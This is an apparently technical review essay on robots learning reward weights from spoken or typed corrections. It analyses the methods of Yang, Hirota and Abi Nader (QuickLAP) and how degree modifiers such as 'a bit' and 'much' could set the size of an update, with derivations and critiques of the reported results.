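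The weights with w · ψ = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin, at right angles to the remark's vector. The remark is likely under the model for weights on one side and unlikely for weights on the other, so the loss acts as a soft half-space constraint that never rules any weights out. Far on the wrong side, the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, and far on the right side it approaches zero. If every remark is "slower", the loss keeps falling as the weights grow in the "slower" direction, so the designer has to stop the training or add a penalty on large weights.

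With a linear reward, the original motion also cancels in the implicit loss. This leaves w · (ψ − ψ′), so the boundary again passes through the origin.

This softness helps when people make mistakes. Suppose a user who always wants less speed says "slower" nine times and "faster" once by accident. If ψ is the vector for "slower" and the vector for "faster" is exactly opposite, the explicit loss is lowest where σ(w · ψ) = 0.9. The learned reward still favours slower motions, and one more correct remark would strengthen that preference.

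### "Slower" on one motion and "faster" on another

The cancellation is a serious problem because it can make two correct remarks contradict each other. The person who wants speed 0.5, for example, correctly says "slower" at speed 1 and "faster" at 0.2. In the linear version of the shared space, "slower" requires w · ψ > 0 and "faster" requires w · ψ < 0, whatever the machine was doing, so no weights satisfy both. The sum of the two losses is lowest at w · ψ = 0, where the model gives each remark a probability of one half, the same as before the person said anything.

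Derived cuts don't have this problem, because they depend on the current motion. In the running example, "slower" at speed 1 gives a < b and "faster" at speed 0.2 gives a > 0.2b, so the best speed is between 0.2 and 1. In the shared space, "slower" adds the same arrow to every motion. Giving the motion vectors extra entries for curved functions of speed wouldn't help, since the original motion still cancels.

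When the person makes one remark more often than the other, the learned reward depends on which motions they saw. Suppose the shown speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The person who wants 0.5 will say "slower" three times out of four. The loss is lowest at w · ψ = ln 3, or about 1.1, and a planner using this reward will pick the slowest motion available. If the shown speeds run from 0 to 0.8 instead, the same person will say "faster" five times out of eight, and the planner will pick the fastest.

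The linear model also treats this person's remarks the same as an erratic person's. A correct "faster" about a slow motion has the same effect on the weights as a mistaken "faster" about a fast one. More remarks don't distinguish the two cases, because the speed of the motion shown, which would tell them apart, has dropped out of the formula.

All of this assumes that the vectors for "slower" and "faster" are exact opposites, but training only pushes them towards opposite sides. If both have a small component in the same third direction, a linear reward can make both remarks likely by putting a large weight on that direction. This would lower the loss without capturing anything about the person's preferred speed.

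### Why a neural reward can escape

Yang and colleagues' reward is a neural network, so the cancellation may not occur. When the reward is nonlinear, the value of a step depends on where it starts.

Let s be a motion's position along the "faster" direction, with the person's preferred speed at s = 0. "Slower" subtracts 1 from s and "faster" adds 1. Suppose the network has learned the reward −4s². From s = 1, "slower" leads to 0 and raises the reward by 4, so the model gives the remark a probability of 98 percent. From s = −1, "faster" also leads to 0 and gets the same probability. Both remarks therefore support a reward that peaks at a middle speed.

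This only works if the space records how fast each motion was. It should, since training arranges motions along the "faster" direction by comparing their speeds. The fixed step length is a bigger problem. From s = 0.3, "slower" leads to −0.7, which overshoots the preferred speed and lowers the reward by 1.6. The correct remark then gets a probability of only 17 percent, and training on it pushes the network away from the correct reward.

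The simulated experiments don't show whether the network learns such a peak in practice. Yang and colleagues' simulated users have linear rewards over features such as height and speed. To choose a topic, a simulated user takes each feature's value in the best motion, subtracts its value in the motion shown, and multiplies the difference by the feature's weight. The features with the largest products are the most likely topics. If a user has a positive weight on speed, the product for speed is positive only when the best motion is faster than the one shown. When the best motion is slower, because speed conflicts with something else, the product is negative and the user will probably talk about another feature. Such a user should seldom say "faster" about one motion and "slower" about another, so the tests contain few of the pairs that would require a curve.

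### Results in simulation

Yang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary preference learning, in which the simulated user watches two motions and picks one. They used three simulated users in each environment and three random starts for each user. Cross-entropy, which is lower when the learned reward's preferences between pairs of motions match the user's more closely, fell faster with remarks than with choices in both environments. The true reward of the motion that the learned reward ranked highest also reached the best possible value sooner with remarks, especially in Meta-World.

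Training on both losses also did better than training on either alone. This supports the implicit loss, but the simulated users behave much as that loss assumes people do. They are more likely to mention the feature whose correction would gain the most, whereas real users may mention whatever is easiest to notice or put into words.

### Ten people and a kitchen robot

The real-world test used a small robot arm in front of a toy kitchen. The arm had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan on the stove, and users could also choose how fast it moved. The researchers trained the shared space on recordings from 321 runs of the arm and kept another 32 for the study. Ten people then taught the robot in two ways, by typing remarks about single motions and by choosing between pairs of motions. Half started with each method. Each person answered 20 queries per method, all about randomly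 chosen motions, and rated the robot's current best motion after every five.

In a survey afterwards, the language method scored 23.9 percent higher on average and led on every attribute. Participants also rated its motions higher over the whole session, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). Nine of the ten people found the language method time-efficient, against one for pairwise choice, and eight found it adaptable, against three. Eight found pairwise choice convenient, against six for language; clicking on one of two motions takes less thought than describing what is wrong with one.

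Each query took 11.3 percent less time with language, including the typing, but the time per query varied more. People watch half as many motions with language, so thinking and typing must have used up much of the time they gained. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview by Bıyık, the senior researcher on the project, describes the method as almost twice as fast in wall-clock time because users watch only one motion. The measured saving per query doesn't support that figure. Language could still be almost twice as fast in the total time needed to reach a given quality, if it also needs fewer queries, but Yang and colleagues don't report that total.

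With the language method, the average rating fell between the fifth and the tenth query, and there is no settled explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after five queries may have been too high by chance, since there were only ten users and their scores varied widely. They also suggest that people are more lenient early on, particularly after watching only five motions instead of ten. A third possible explanation is the contradiction between "slower" and "faster". As remarks about random motions build up, a user who prefers a middle speed will have given some of each, and a network with so few examples may not have found the peak that reconciles them. Nobody has tested this, but a simple test would be to compare users who wanted a middle speed with users who wanted the robot as fast or as slow as possible.

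The shared space also limits what people can talk about. Yang and colleagues say their model can only handle remarks about objects in its training data, so a new kitchen with a kettle would need new recordings. *ROSETTA*, a framework from 2026, avoids that kind of offline training by using large pretrained models to turn free-form preferences into reward functions written as code.

### Editing the motion or learning the reward

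The procedure that edits motions without learning a reward uses the same shared space. After each remark, it picks the stored motion, with vector φ′, that maximises

ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖ · ‖φ‖)

The formula may explain why this procedure can cycle among good motions without reaching the best one. If all the motion vectors had the same length, the current motion would lower every candidate's score by the same amount and so wouldn't affect the choice. "Higher" would always select the motion farthest along the "higher" direction. The user might then find that this motion passes too close to the bottle and say "farther from the bottle". That would select the most distant motion, which might be low, and the user would say "higher" again. In practice the procedure only tends to loop, because the lengths vary and training only keeps them below about 1. Tien and colleagues, who used the same formula,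 thought that improving one feature could worsen another and lower the reward. They didn't see this happen, and they suspect that their stored set was too small to show it.

Reward learning, which uses every earlier remark, reached the best available motion in the simulations. This is good evidence for learning a reward, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the two procedures under the same conditions. They started the editing runs from a poor motion and tracked the reward round by round. They trained the reward learner on remarks about random motions, then had it choose from the whole test set.

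The kitchen study doesn't settle the matter either. The ten people also tried the editing procedure, for up to ten rounds or until they were satisfied. They rated the experience and the speed of adaptation well, but the distribution of the number of rounds they needed had two peaks. Yang and colleagues guess that the 32 stored motions didn't include what some users wanted. If so, a learned reward couldn't have satisfied those users either, as long as the robot had to choose from the same 32.

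### Choosing which motion to show

Random motions waste some of the user's effort. If a robot already knows that someone's preferred speed is below 1, showing them a motion at speed 2 will only produce another "slower". Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the method so that the robot picks the motion whose remark should teach it the most. It maximises the mutual information between the remark l and the weights w, given the motion Q on show:

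H(l | Q) − E[H(l | Q, w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the remark. The second is small when a user with any particular weights would know what to say. Possible users therefore disagree with each other about a good query, but each has a clear opinion. In the speed example, a good query is a speed near the middle of the remaining range, much as the cutting method places its estimate near the centre of the region.

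To compute these terms, the robot needs a model of which remark a user would make. Hirota and colleagues assume for this purpose that the reward is linear in the motion vector and that the weights and motion vectors all have length of about 1. The best motion's vector is then the same as w, because two vectors of length 1 have their largest product when they coincide. The probability of a remark with vector ψ is proportional to

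ψ · (w − φ)

so it depends on how well the remark matches the difference between the best motion and the one on show. (Taken literally, the formula gives a negative number for remarks that point the wrong way, so it works as a probability only among remarks that point roughly the right way.)

If the model compares the current motion with the best one, instead of adding a step of fixed length, the current motion no longer cancels out. "Slower" then favours weights whose best motion is slower than the current one, and "faster" on a slow motion sets a lower limit on the best motion's speed. The two corrections are therefore consistent, and a linear reward can fit both. However, Hirota and colleagues use this model mainly to choose queries. Their main method still trains a neural reward on the explicit and implicit losses, with an added hyperparameter that weights the implicit loss.

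Hirota and colleagues also tested a version that used the linear weights from this model directly as the reward. It did worse than the neural reward in both simulated environments, and its results fluctuated from one query to the next. They attribute this to its drawing a fresh sample of weights each time. The simulated users again had linear rewards, so this comparison is weak evidence about people who want a middle value.

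The simulations covered five users in Robosuite and three in Meta-World. Active queries lowered the cross-entropy faster than random ones, and random language queries did better than pairwise choices. With pairwise choices, the motion the robot ranked highest got worse over time, even as the robot's average agreement with the user improved. Hirota and colleagues also tried two methods that train several reward networks and use the disagreement between them to choose a query. These came close but had higher cross-entropy in both environments. They suggest this was probably because the networks were too similar for their disagreement to be useful.

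A new group of ten people tried the active version on the kitchen robot. Their survey scores were 8.31 percent higher on average than with random queries. Replacing pairwise choices with remarks had produced a much larger gain of 23.9 percent.

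## The correction as an estimated shift in the weights

In Yang and colleagues' shared space, every remark moves the motion by a step of about the same length. Abi Nader and colleagues' system, QuickLAP, works on the weights directly. It assumes that people compare the machine's motion with the one they want, then choose words that, if understood, would move the machine's weights ŵ to their own weights w. The remark therefore conveys the gap w − ŵ, and a language model estimates both its direction and its size.

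A person who says "farther from the table" is not thinking about reward weights, so treating the remark as a change in a weight needs some justification. An old result from economics provides part of it.

### Why raising a weight is safe

Suppose the planner responds to weights w with a motion whose features are Φ, and to weights w′ with one whose features are Φ′. Each motion is the best available under its own weights, so

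w · Φ ≥ w · Φ′

w′ · Φ′ ≥ w′ · Φ

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

(w′ − w) · (Φ′ − Φ) ≥ 0

The University of Wisconsin's *Firms and Production* derives the same inequality, which economists call the law of supply, for a firm that decides what to produce at given prices. Prices correspond to weights, and quantities of goods to features. The law carries over because finding the best features under a linear reward means maximising a linear function over the set of attainable features, as *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) points out. Wolitzky's *Monotone Comparative Statics, with Applications to Producer Theory* states the law without any condition on the shape of that set, so it also holds for a robot that can only choose from a short list of motions.

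If a single weight rises by δ and the others stay fixed, the inequality becomes δ · (Φ′ᵢ − Φᵢ) ≥ 0, so feature i either rises or stays the same. In the running example, raising a from 1 to 2 raises the best speed from 1 to 2. Raising b from 1 to 2 instead lowers the best speed to 0.5, which raises the feature −v²/2 from −0.5 to −0.125. A robot that responds to "farther from the table" by raising its weight on distance won't come closer than it would have with the old weights, in this situation or any later one.

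The inequality doesn't determine how much the feature will rise. A robot with 32 stored motions may keep choosing the same one until the weight passes some threshold. Other features may also get worse. If the machine raises two weights at once, the guarantee covers only their combined effect. For example, a car told to "stay away" might raise its weights on distance to cones and distance to other cars. It may then pass closer to another car if that gives it enough extra room around a cone.

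The inequality also requires an exact planner. If each plan can fall short of the best reward by up to ε, the zero on the right becomes −2ε, and the feature could fall by as much as 2ε/δ. QuickLAP's simulated car plans five timesteps ahead, at 30 steps a second, takes the first action and plans again. The inequality applies to each of these short plans but not to the whole drive, so a car that swerves early to gain clearance may end up next to another cone.

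### Many gaps fit one remark

The inequality constrains the change in features given a gap in the weights, but a learner has to infer the gap from "slower", and more than one gap fits. Scaling the weights doesn't affect the motion, so a person who wants speed 0.5 could have weights (0.5, 1) or (2, 4). From a current estimate of (1, 1), the gap is (−0.5, 0) in the first case and (1, 3) in the second. A language model asked to estimate the gap therefore has no single right answer unless something else fixes the scale.

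Both gaps do agree with the feature change the person wants. Slowing from 1 to 0.5 changes the features by (−0.5, 0.375), and multiplying this by the gaps gives 0.25 and 0.625, which are both positive. The same is true of any correction that improves the motion. The person's weights give w · ΔΦ > 0, and because the current motion is best under ŵ, ŵ · ΔΦ ≤ 0. Subtracting gives

(w − ŵ) · ΔΦ > 0

This is again a half-space, but for a change of ordinary size rather than a very small one. It therefore constrains the direction of the shift but not its size. In QuickLAP, the size depends on the language model, the push that accompanies the remark, and limits that the designers set.

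### Mask, shift and confidence

QuickLAP is designed for people to speak while they push or steer. For each correction, it calls GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, twice. The first call supplies the remark and the change that the push made to each feature, and the model returns a mask, a list with a 1 for each feature the remark is about and a 0 for the rest. A driver who steers around a cone also leaves the centre of the lane, so the push alone suggests that they care less about lane position. If they say "Steer clear of the cone", the mask should keep the cone feature and drop the lane feature. The prompt includes a warning that a feature can change a lot and still be irrelevant.

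In the second call, the model also receives the current weights. It returns a shift μᵢ for each feature and a confidence mᵢ between 0 and 1. For example, "Stay away!" said near a cone and a car should produce cautious shifts with moderate confidence for both, while "Stay away from cones" should produce a large shift with high confidence for cones only.

This second prompt specifies a shift between 0 and 6, and later a change "with direction". Taken literally, the range excludes negative shifts, so a remark could never lower a weight. This did little harm in the driving tests, where every remark called for caution or clearance. But if a robot's speed feature rises with speed, "slower" would most naturally mean a negative shift. The prompt also describes the weights it lists as those "after a Physical Intervention Update", whereas the formula adds the shift to the weights before any update.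 If that description is accurate, the model is estimating the shift from the wrong starting weights.

Other systems ask a language model for the weights themselves. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model reads an instruction and returns five weights between 0 and 5. These control an extra reward about one-twentieth the size of the main one, so a bad answer can't dominate. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) has a model propose a complete set of weights after each round of training a simulated racing car, based on the earlier weights and measurements such as success rate and average speed. The rate at which the car left the road fell from 83.2 to 14.8 percent, and its average speed rose from 121.3 to 135.2 km/h.

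The racing result is good evidence that language models can choose useful weights when they can see how their earlier choices turned out. QuickLAP's task is harder because it requires a shift of roughly the right size from one remark and one push. But a shift keeps what the machine learned from earlier corrections, which a new set of weights might discard.

### The closed-form update

QuickLAP treats the model's shift as a noisy measurement of the true gap. For each feature, μᵢ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean wᵢ − ŵᵢ and a variance that depends on the confidence. The appendix gives the variance as

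σᵢ² = k²(1 − mᵢ)² / (ε + mᵢ)²

where k sets the scale and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. High confidence means low variance, so the measurement counts for more.

The mask enters through the prior, which is a Gaussian centred on the current weight. Its precision Λᵢ, which is one divided by its variance, measures how strongly the weight resists change. With the settings in the experiments, Λᵢ is about 1 for a relevant feature and about a million for an irrelevant one. The push adds the same term as in Losey and colleagues' derivation, wᵢΔΦᵢ. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a weight is then

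wᵢΔΦᵢ − Λᵢ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²/2 − (μᵢ − (wᵢ − ŵᵢ))²/(2σᵢ²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable weight:

new wᵢ = ŵᵢ + (σᵢ²ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

The amount added is a weighted average of ΔΦᵢ/Λᵢ, the update the push would produce alone, and μᵢ, the language model's shift. The coefficient on μᵢ is 1/(Λᵢσᵢ² + 1).

Suppose a push increases a car's distance-to-cone feature by 0.4, and the model proposes a shift of 2. With Λ = k = 1 and ε small enough to ignore, the update depends on confidence as follows. The last column uses a different variance formula from the paper's main text, k(1 − m)/(ε + m), which has no squares.

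| Confidence | Share of the shift | Update | Update with the main text's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1.98 | 1.84 |

With the main text's formula and these settings, the shift's share equals the confidence. The appendix formula pushes the share towards 0 or 1. The experiments probably used the appendix formula, because the list of settings includes a power of 2. The list also includes a confidence scale of 1.2. If this scale is k, the update at confidence 0.5 would be 1.06.

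Confidence therefore affects the size of the update as well as its reliability. In the example, raising the model's reported confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 0.78 to the weight, even though the proposed shift stays the same. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the shifts are right on average and that the confidence scores reflect the real uncertainty. They describe calibrating language models as an open challenge.

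The formula may also count the push twice. It treats the shift as a new measurement, but the model already has ΔΦ when it estimates the shift. If the model gives a large shift because the push was large, the push affects the new weight both through the shift and through its own term.

The mask also fails when the confidence is exactly 1. The variance is then zero and the whole shift goes through, even for a feature that the mask marks as irrelevant. This is harmless only if the estimated shift is zero.

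### The cap ties the words to the push

To prevent instability, QuickLAP limits each shift to five times the feature change:

|μᵢ| ≤ 5 · |ΔΦᵢ|

In the example, the limit is 5 × 0.4 = 2, so the cap leaves the shift of 2 unchanged. It would reduce a shift of 6 to 2. When Λ is 1, the push alone would change the weight by ΔΦ, so a remark can make the update at most five times as large as the push alone would. A remark can also reverse the update, because the cap keeps the sign of the shift.

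If the person only calls out "slower" without pushing, ΔΦ is zero, so the cap is zero and QuickLAP with this cap learns nothing from the remark. Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by speech alone to future work. A remark also can't change the weight on a feature that the push left unchanged, such as the distance to a cone that is out of range.

The cap probably helps the weights settle. A language model without access to the person's weights can't detect when the gap has closed, so it might propose another shift of 3 each time the person says "stay away". But as the motion gets closer to what the person wants, their pushes should change the features less, which lowers the cap. The size of QuickLAP's language update therefore depends partly on the person's pushes.

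### Simulated drivers and a simulated arm

The driving experiments used four road scenes. The simplest had two lanes and a cone. The others added a puddle, then another car, then a fourth lane and more obstacles. The reward features included distance to cones, cars and puddles, position in the lane, staying on the road, and closeness to a target speed. The simulated driver's reward gave the most weight to cones and other cars. In the largest scenes, the true weights were 50 for cars, 40 for cones, 20 for staying on the road, 5 for speed, 3 for puddles and 2.5 for lane position.

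The driver intervened up to four times per drive. A planner with access to the true weights generated the pushes, so they contained none of the errors a real driver would make. Each push came with one of six remarks, from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." Abi Nader and colleagues compared QuickLAP with learning from pushes alone and with a masked version, which used the mask to select the weights a push could change but did not use the shift or confidence. They ran 600 simulations in total.

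After one intervention, QuickLAP had a lower error than either alternative had after four. The masked version did much worse than the full system, so most of the gain came from the shift rather than from knowing which features the remark was about. The error also depended on the wording. Averaged over the four scenes, it was 0.17 for "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 for "Be careful", compared with 0.51 for pushes alone.

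"Be careful." names no feature, but it helped so much because the language model also received the feature changes caused by the push. These showed that the car had moved away from the cone, so the model could infer what the remark referred to. When Abi Nader and colleagues withheld the feature changes and current weights, the error rose substantially, because vague remarks alone didn't identify a feature.

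The "language only" version drops the push from the update formula, but its language model still receives the feature changes that the push caused. In the largest driving scene, this version's error was 0.202, compared with 0.206 for the full system. With a simulated arm that had to carry a block past an obstacle, the errors were 0.043 for "language only", 0.044 for the full system and 0.102 for pushes alone. These results show that a language model can turn a remark and a measured push into a useful shift, but not what it could do with the remark alone.

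None of the twelve remarks in the two sets of simulations contained a comparative, such as "farther" or "slower", or a degree modifier, such as "a bit" or "much". The remarks to the arm included "Go left", "Get away" and "AHH!". The experiments support estimating a shift from speech in general, but they don't test whether the size of that shift follows the speaker's words.

### Checking the "over 70%" figure

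The abstract of the published paper reports that QuickLAP reduces learning error by "over 70%" (Abi Nader and colleagues' wording) compared with both pushes alone and simpler ways of combining speech with pushes. The results for the individual driving scenes are more mixed:

| Scene | Pushes alone | Masked | QuickLAP | Reduction from pushes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
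| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

Averaged over all four scenes, the error was 59 percent lower than with pushes alone and 44 percent lower than with the masked version. For the arm, it was 56 percent lower than with pushes alone. The headline figure fits the two simplest scenes when the comparison is with pushes alone, but only the scene with the puddle when it is with the masked version. The gains were smallest on the busier roads, where a push changes more features at once and speech ought to be most useful for separating them.

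The puddle result also has an impossible error bar. The paper reports a mean error of 0.0761 ± 0.1090 and labels the second number a standard error. The errors being averaged can't be negative, and the standard error of non-negative numbers can't exceed their mean. The mean is consistent with the paper's separate results for each remark, so the mistake is probably in the error bar.

The sizes of the errors also do not seem to fit the stated measure, which divides the squared distance between the normalised weight vectors by the number of features. By that formula, giving all four features equal weight in the cone scene would score 0.13, which is better than QuickLAP's 0.21. Without the division, equal weights would score 0.50, and QuickLAP would be clearly better. The driving results therefore probably leave out the division. The percentage reductions are the same either way, because the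 divisor cancels.

### Tests with people

In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a simulated Franka arm with a 3D mouse while explaining their corrections aloud. They first watched the motion they were supposed to teach, then made three rounds of corrections. Both QuickLAP and its "language only" version had lower errors than learning from pushes alone, and their errors were similar, as in the simulations.

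Processing a correction took about three to six seconds, including a second of recording, one or two seconds of transcription, and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each call to the language model. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 to 80 metres in that time. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and faster transcription could bring the delay below a second.

The main study put 15 non-experts, mostly from the local campus, at a steering wheel connected to the driving simulator. Each person taught the car with three methods, in a different road scene each time, and the researchers varied the order and pairings. Participants again saw the target behaviour in advance. The average results were:

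| Measure | Pushes alone | "Language only" | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the learned weights | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Overall rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Understandable | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaborative | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than that of pushes alone (p = 0.040) and "language only" (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it significantly higher than both. They also found it significantly more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone. The differences in ease of use and predictability weren't significant, and every method averaged below 3 on both seven-point scales.

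QuickLAP's error was 21 percent lower than with pushes alone, a much smaller reduction than the headline figure. If the study used the same true weights as the simulations and also left out the division, equal weights would have scored about 0.54 in all three scenes. QuickLAP did somewhat better, and the other two methods did slightly worse. The study is still useful evidence for combining speech with pushes, but it had only 15 participants, and they all aimed for a behaviour the researchers had chosen.

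"Language only" lost its advantage with these participants. They often made remarks such as "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any feature in the car's reward. A person might say this to avoid a cone or because they prefer that lane, and a shift in the weights must either reflect one explanation or be divided between both. Abi Nader and colleagues argue that QuickLAP performed better because it gives the push more influence when confidence in a remark is low.

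Speech also sometimes made up for a bad push. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. Suppose the push lowered the distance feature by 0.4 and the language model proposed a shift of +2. With the earlier example's settings, the weight would rise by 1.97 at confidence 0.9 and by 0.8 at confidence 0.5, but fall by 0.37 at confidence 0.1. The machine could detect the conflict directly by multiplying each feature's change by its proposed weight shift and summing the results. If the push improves the motion and the shift is right, the sum must be positive, and here it is negative. QuickLAP averages the two signals without making this check, so whether the car learns to avoid the obstacle depends on the confidence the language model reports.

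## Whether "a bit" and "much too" set the size of the update

Abi Nader and colleagues ask a language model how far each weight should move. Jin and colleagues ignore size because people who push a robot easily overshoot, but people often mention size when they speak. A machine that keeps only the direction treats both "a bit slower" and "much too fast" as "slower".

The argument for ignoring size is weaker for words than for pushes. Every push has an exact size, even if the person only meant to nudge the robot, whereas "a bit slower" is inexact, so a machine can treat it as a range without losing anything the person meant. The hard parts are choosing the range, since one person's "a bit" may be another's "much", and turning a range of speeds into a change in reward weights.

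Jin and colleagues' method also becomes sensitive to the size of corrections when the machine averages several of them before a cut. Each correction is a vector of changes to the motor inputs, and a longer vector shifts the average more. If one strong correction points left and two weak ones point right, the average can point left.

### Degree modifiers as bounds on a gap

*Measurement scales* gives the example "Anna is 3 cm taller than Zoe", where "3 cm" is the gap between the two heights. Degree modifiers fill the same place in "a bit slower" and "much slower", but they give a range instead of a figure, with "a bit" putting an upper bound on the gap and "much" a lower bound.

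Words like "a bit" and "much too" can be useful even if people don't agree on the numbers they stand for. Bylinina, Tikhonov and Garmash (2021), in *Old BERT, New Tricks*, explain that a degree modifier changes how much of a property something must have for a sentence to be true. Mary has to be much taller to count as "extremely tall" than as "somewhat tall", so the modifiers can be ordered. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, notes that people in earlier studies tended to put vague expressions in the same order even when they attached different numbers to them.

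Older work in psychology tried to measure the effect of such words. Hersh and Caramazza describe a study by Mosier, whose subjects rated how favourable various adjectives were, alone and with words such as "very" or "extremely". Adding the intensifier moved the rating further from neutral. *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* used Mosier's data to test whether some adverbs multiply the value of the adjective. Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, developed this into a general rule that an adverb such as "slightly" or "extremely" multiplies an adjective's intensity by a roughly stable factor.

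The rule needs some adjustment for corrections because "very slow" is measured from a neutral speed that the listener has to guess, while "much slower" is measured from the current speed, which is known. If the rule carries over, "much" multiplies the cut that "slower" alone would suggest. For example, if "slower" usually means a cut of 0.3 and "much" has a factor of 1.5, "much slower" means a cut of 0.45. The machine can't calculate this without the 0.3, which the word "slower" doesn't specify.

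In *SlopeSeeker*, Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024) measured factors of this kind for lines on a chart. Participants chose an arrow whose slope matched a word such as "falling", then chose arrows for phrases such as "slowly falling" and "sharply falling". Each adverb's factor was the angle chosen with the adverb divided by the angle chosen without it. The most common values were about 0.4 for "slowly", 0.6 for "gradually", 1.3 for "quickly" and 1.5 for "sharply".

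These human data are useful, but they probably make the words' effects look more consistent than they are. Bendeck and colleagues removed answers in which "slowly" made a slope steeper or "sharply" made it gentler, and participants couldn't give a modified phrase the same arrow as the plain word. The arrows also stopped at vertical, so anyone who chose 60 degrees for "falling" couldn't give "sharply" a factor above 1.5. The slope of a stock price is also very different from the speed of a robot arm near someone's face.

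A person who says "too fast" means that the speed has passed some limit, which may not be the speed they like best. Someone might accept any speed up to 0.9 but prefer 0.5. At speed 1, they could truthfully say "a bit too fast" because the machine is only just over the limit, even though they want it to go half as fast. "Much too fast" is safer to interpret, because if the limit is far below the current speed, the preferred speed must be at least as far below it.

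### From phrases to inequalities

In the running example, the best speed is a/b and the machine moves at speed 1. Suppose a designer takes "much slower" to mean that the best speed is at most half the current speed, and "a bit slower" to mean that it is at least 0.8 times the current speed. Multiplying by b, which is positive, turns these into linear constraints on the weights. The last column starts from the same box as before, with both weights between 0 and 2.

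| Remark at speed 1 | Constraint | Best speeds left | Area left (from 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slower" | a < b | below 1 | 2 |
| "much slower" | a ≤ 0.5b | 0.5 or less | 1 |
| "a bit slower" | 0.8b ≤ a < b | 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 |

"A bit slower" is the most informative of the three, although it describes the smallest change. It cuts the region from both sides and narrows it more than three plain corrections did in the earlier cutting-plane example. "Much too fast" gives the same constraint as "much slower". "A bit too fast" gives only a < b, because the preferred speed may be well below the limit.

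The constraint for "much slower" requires the reward's slope at speed 0.5, which is a − 0.5b, to be zero or negative. This means that if the machine halved its speed, the person still wouldn't say "faster". For a robot with many features, a designer could build a half-speed version of the current motion and compute the rates of change g there instead of at the current motion. This is only an approximation, because the person's best motion may also differ from the current one in height or distance, and the set of weights whose best motion is at most half as fast may not be a half-space.

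A weaker reading is that the person would prefer speed 0.5 to speed 1. This gives a ≤ 0.75b, as the push to 0.5 does. It keeps the weights of a person whose best speed is 0.6 and who thinks of a 40 percent cut as "much slower". The stronger constraint permanently removes those weights, even though the person made no mistake.

"A bit" carries a different risk, because people also use it to be polite or cautious. A patient may ask a nurse to press "a bit" less hard when they want much less pressure. Others may want to try a small change before deciding. In both cases the person wants less of something, so the direction is right, but the lower bound of 0.8 may be wrong. A designer who is unsure could drop that bound and keep only a < b.

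Unlike plain corrections, corrections that include a size can reveal a mistake by contradicting earlier remarks. Suppose a person whose best speed is 0.3 says "slower" at 1 and then, by mistake, "faster" at 0.5. The machine tries 0.75, and the person says "much slower", which the machine takes to mean that the best speed is at most 0.375. This contradicts the earlier "faster", which put the best speed above 0.5, so a remark or the machine's threshold for "much" must be wrong. The machine can then ask the person or test 0.5 again.

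A softer method avoids thresholds by estimating how often people with different preferences would use each phrase. The following figures are invented, for a machine that moves at speed 1:

| Best speed | "a bit slower" | "slower" | "much slower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

If the three candidate best speeds start out equally likely, hearing "a bit slower" raises the probability of 0.9 to 67 percent and lowers that of 0.3 to 11 percent. Hearing "much slower" gives 7 percent for 0.9 and 67 percent for 0.3. A plain "slower" makes 0.6 the most likely, at 44 percent, because a person who wanted either extreme would more often add a modifier. The polite patient remains possible in every case. This method requires someone to measure the table, preferably for the same kind of robot and task.

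### Scaling the step, the shift or the confidence

A designer who learns weights by small updates instead of cuts could use a larger step for "much" and a smaller one for "a bit". In the running example, let the update move the weights in the direction (−1, 1), which lowers a and raises b by the same amount.

| Remark | Step | New best speed from (1, 1) | New best speed from (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
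| "a bit slower" | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| "slower" | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| "much slower" | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

"Much slower" has more effect than "a bit slower" in both columns, but "much slower" from (10, 10) has less effect than "a bit slower" from (1, 1). As with a push, the effect depends on the scale of the weights, which the person can't see. Rescaling the weights to a fixed length before each update would remove this difference, but the designer still wouldn't know which step size corresponds to "a bit".

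QuickLAP's proposed shifts have the same problem. QuickLAP prompts the language model to consider the current weights and the scale of the features, but the range of shifts stays at 0 to 6. A shift of 6 is six times a weight of 1 but only 15% of a weight of 40, which is the true weight on cones in three of the four driving scenes. "Much farther" with a light touch may also have little effect because of QuickLAP's cap.

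Using the modifier to set the confidence would be a mistake in QuickLAP, because someone can be quite sure that they want a small change. Suppose a driver pushes the car so that its distance-to-cone feature rises by 0.4, and says "just a bit farther". The language model proposes a shift of 0.1. With the earlier example's settings, the weight rises by 0.10 if the confidence is 0.9 and by 0.40 if it is 0.1. Low confidence therefore makes the update follow the push instead of "a bit", so the weight rises by more than the driver asked for.

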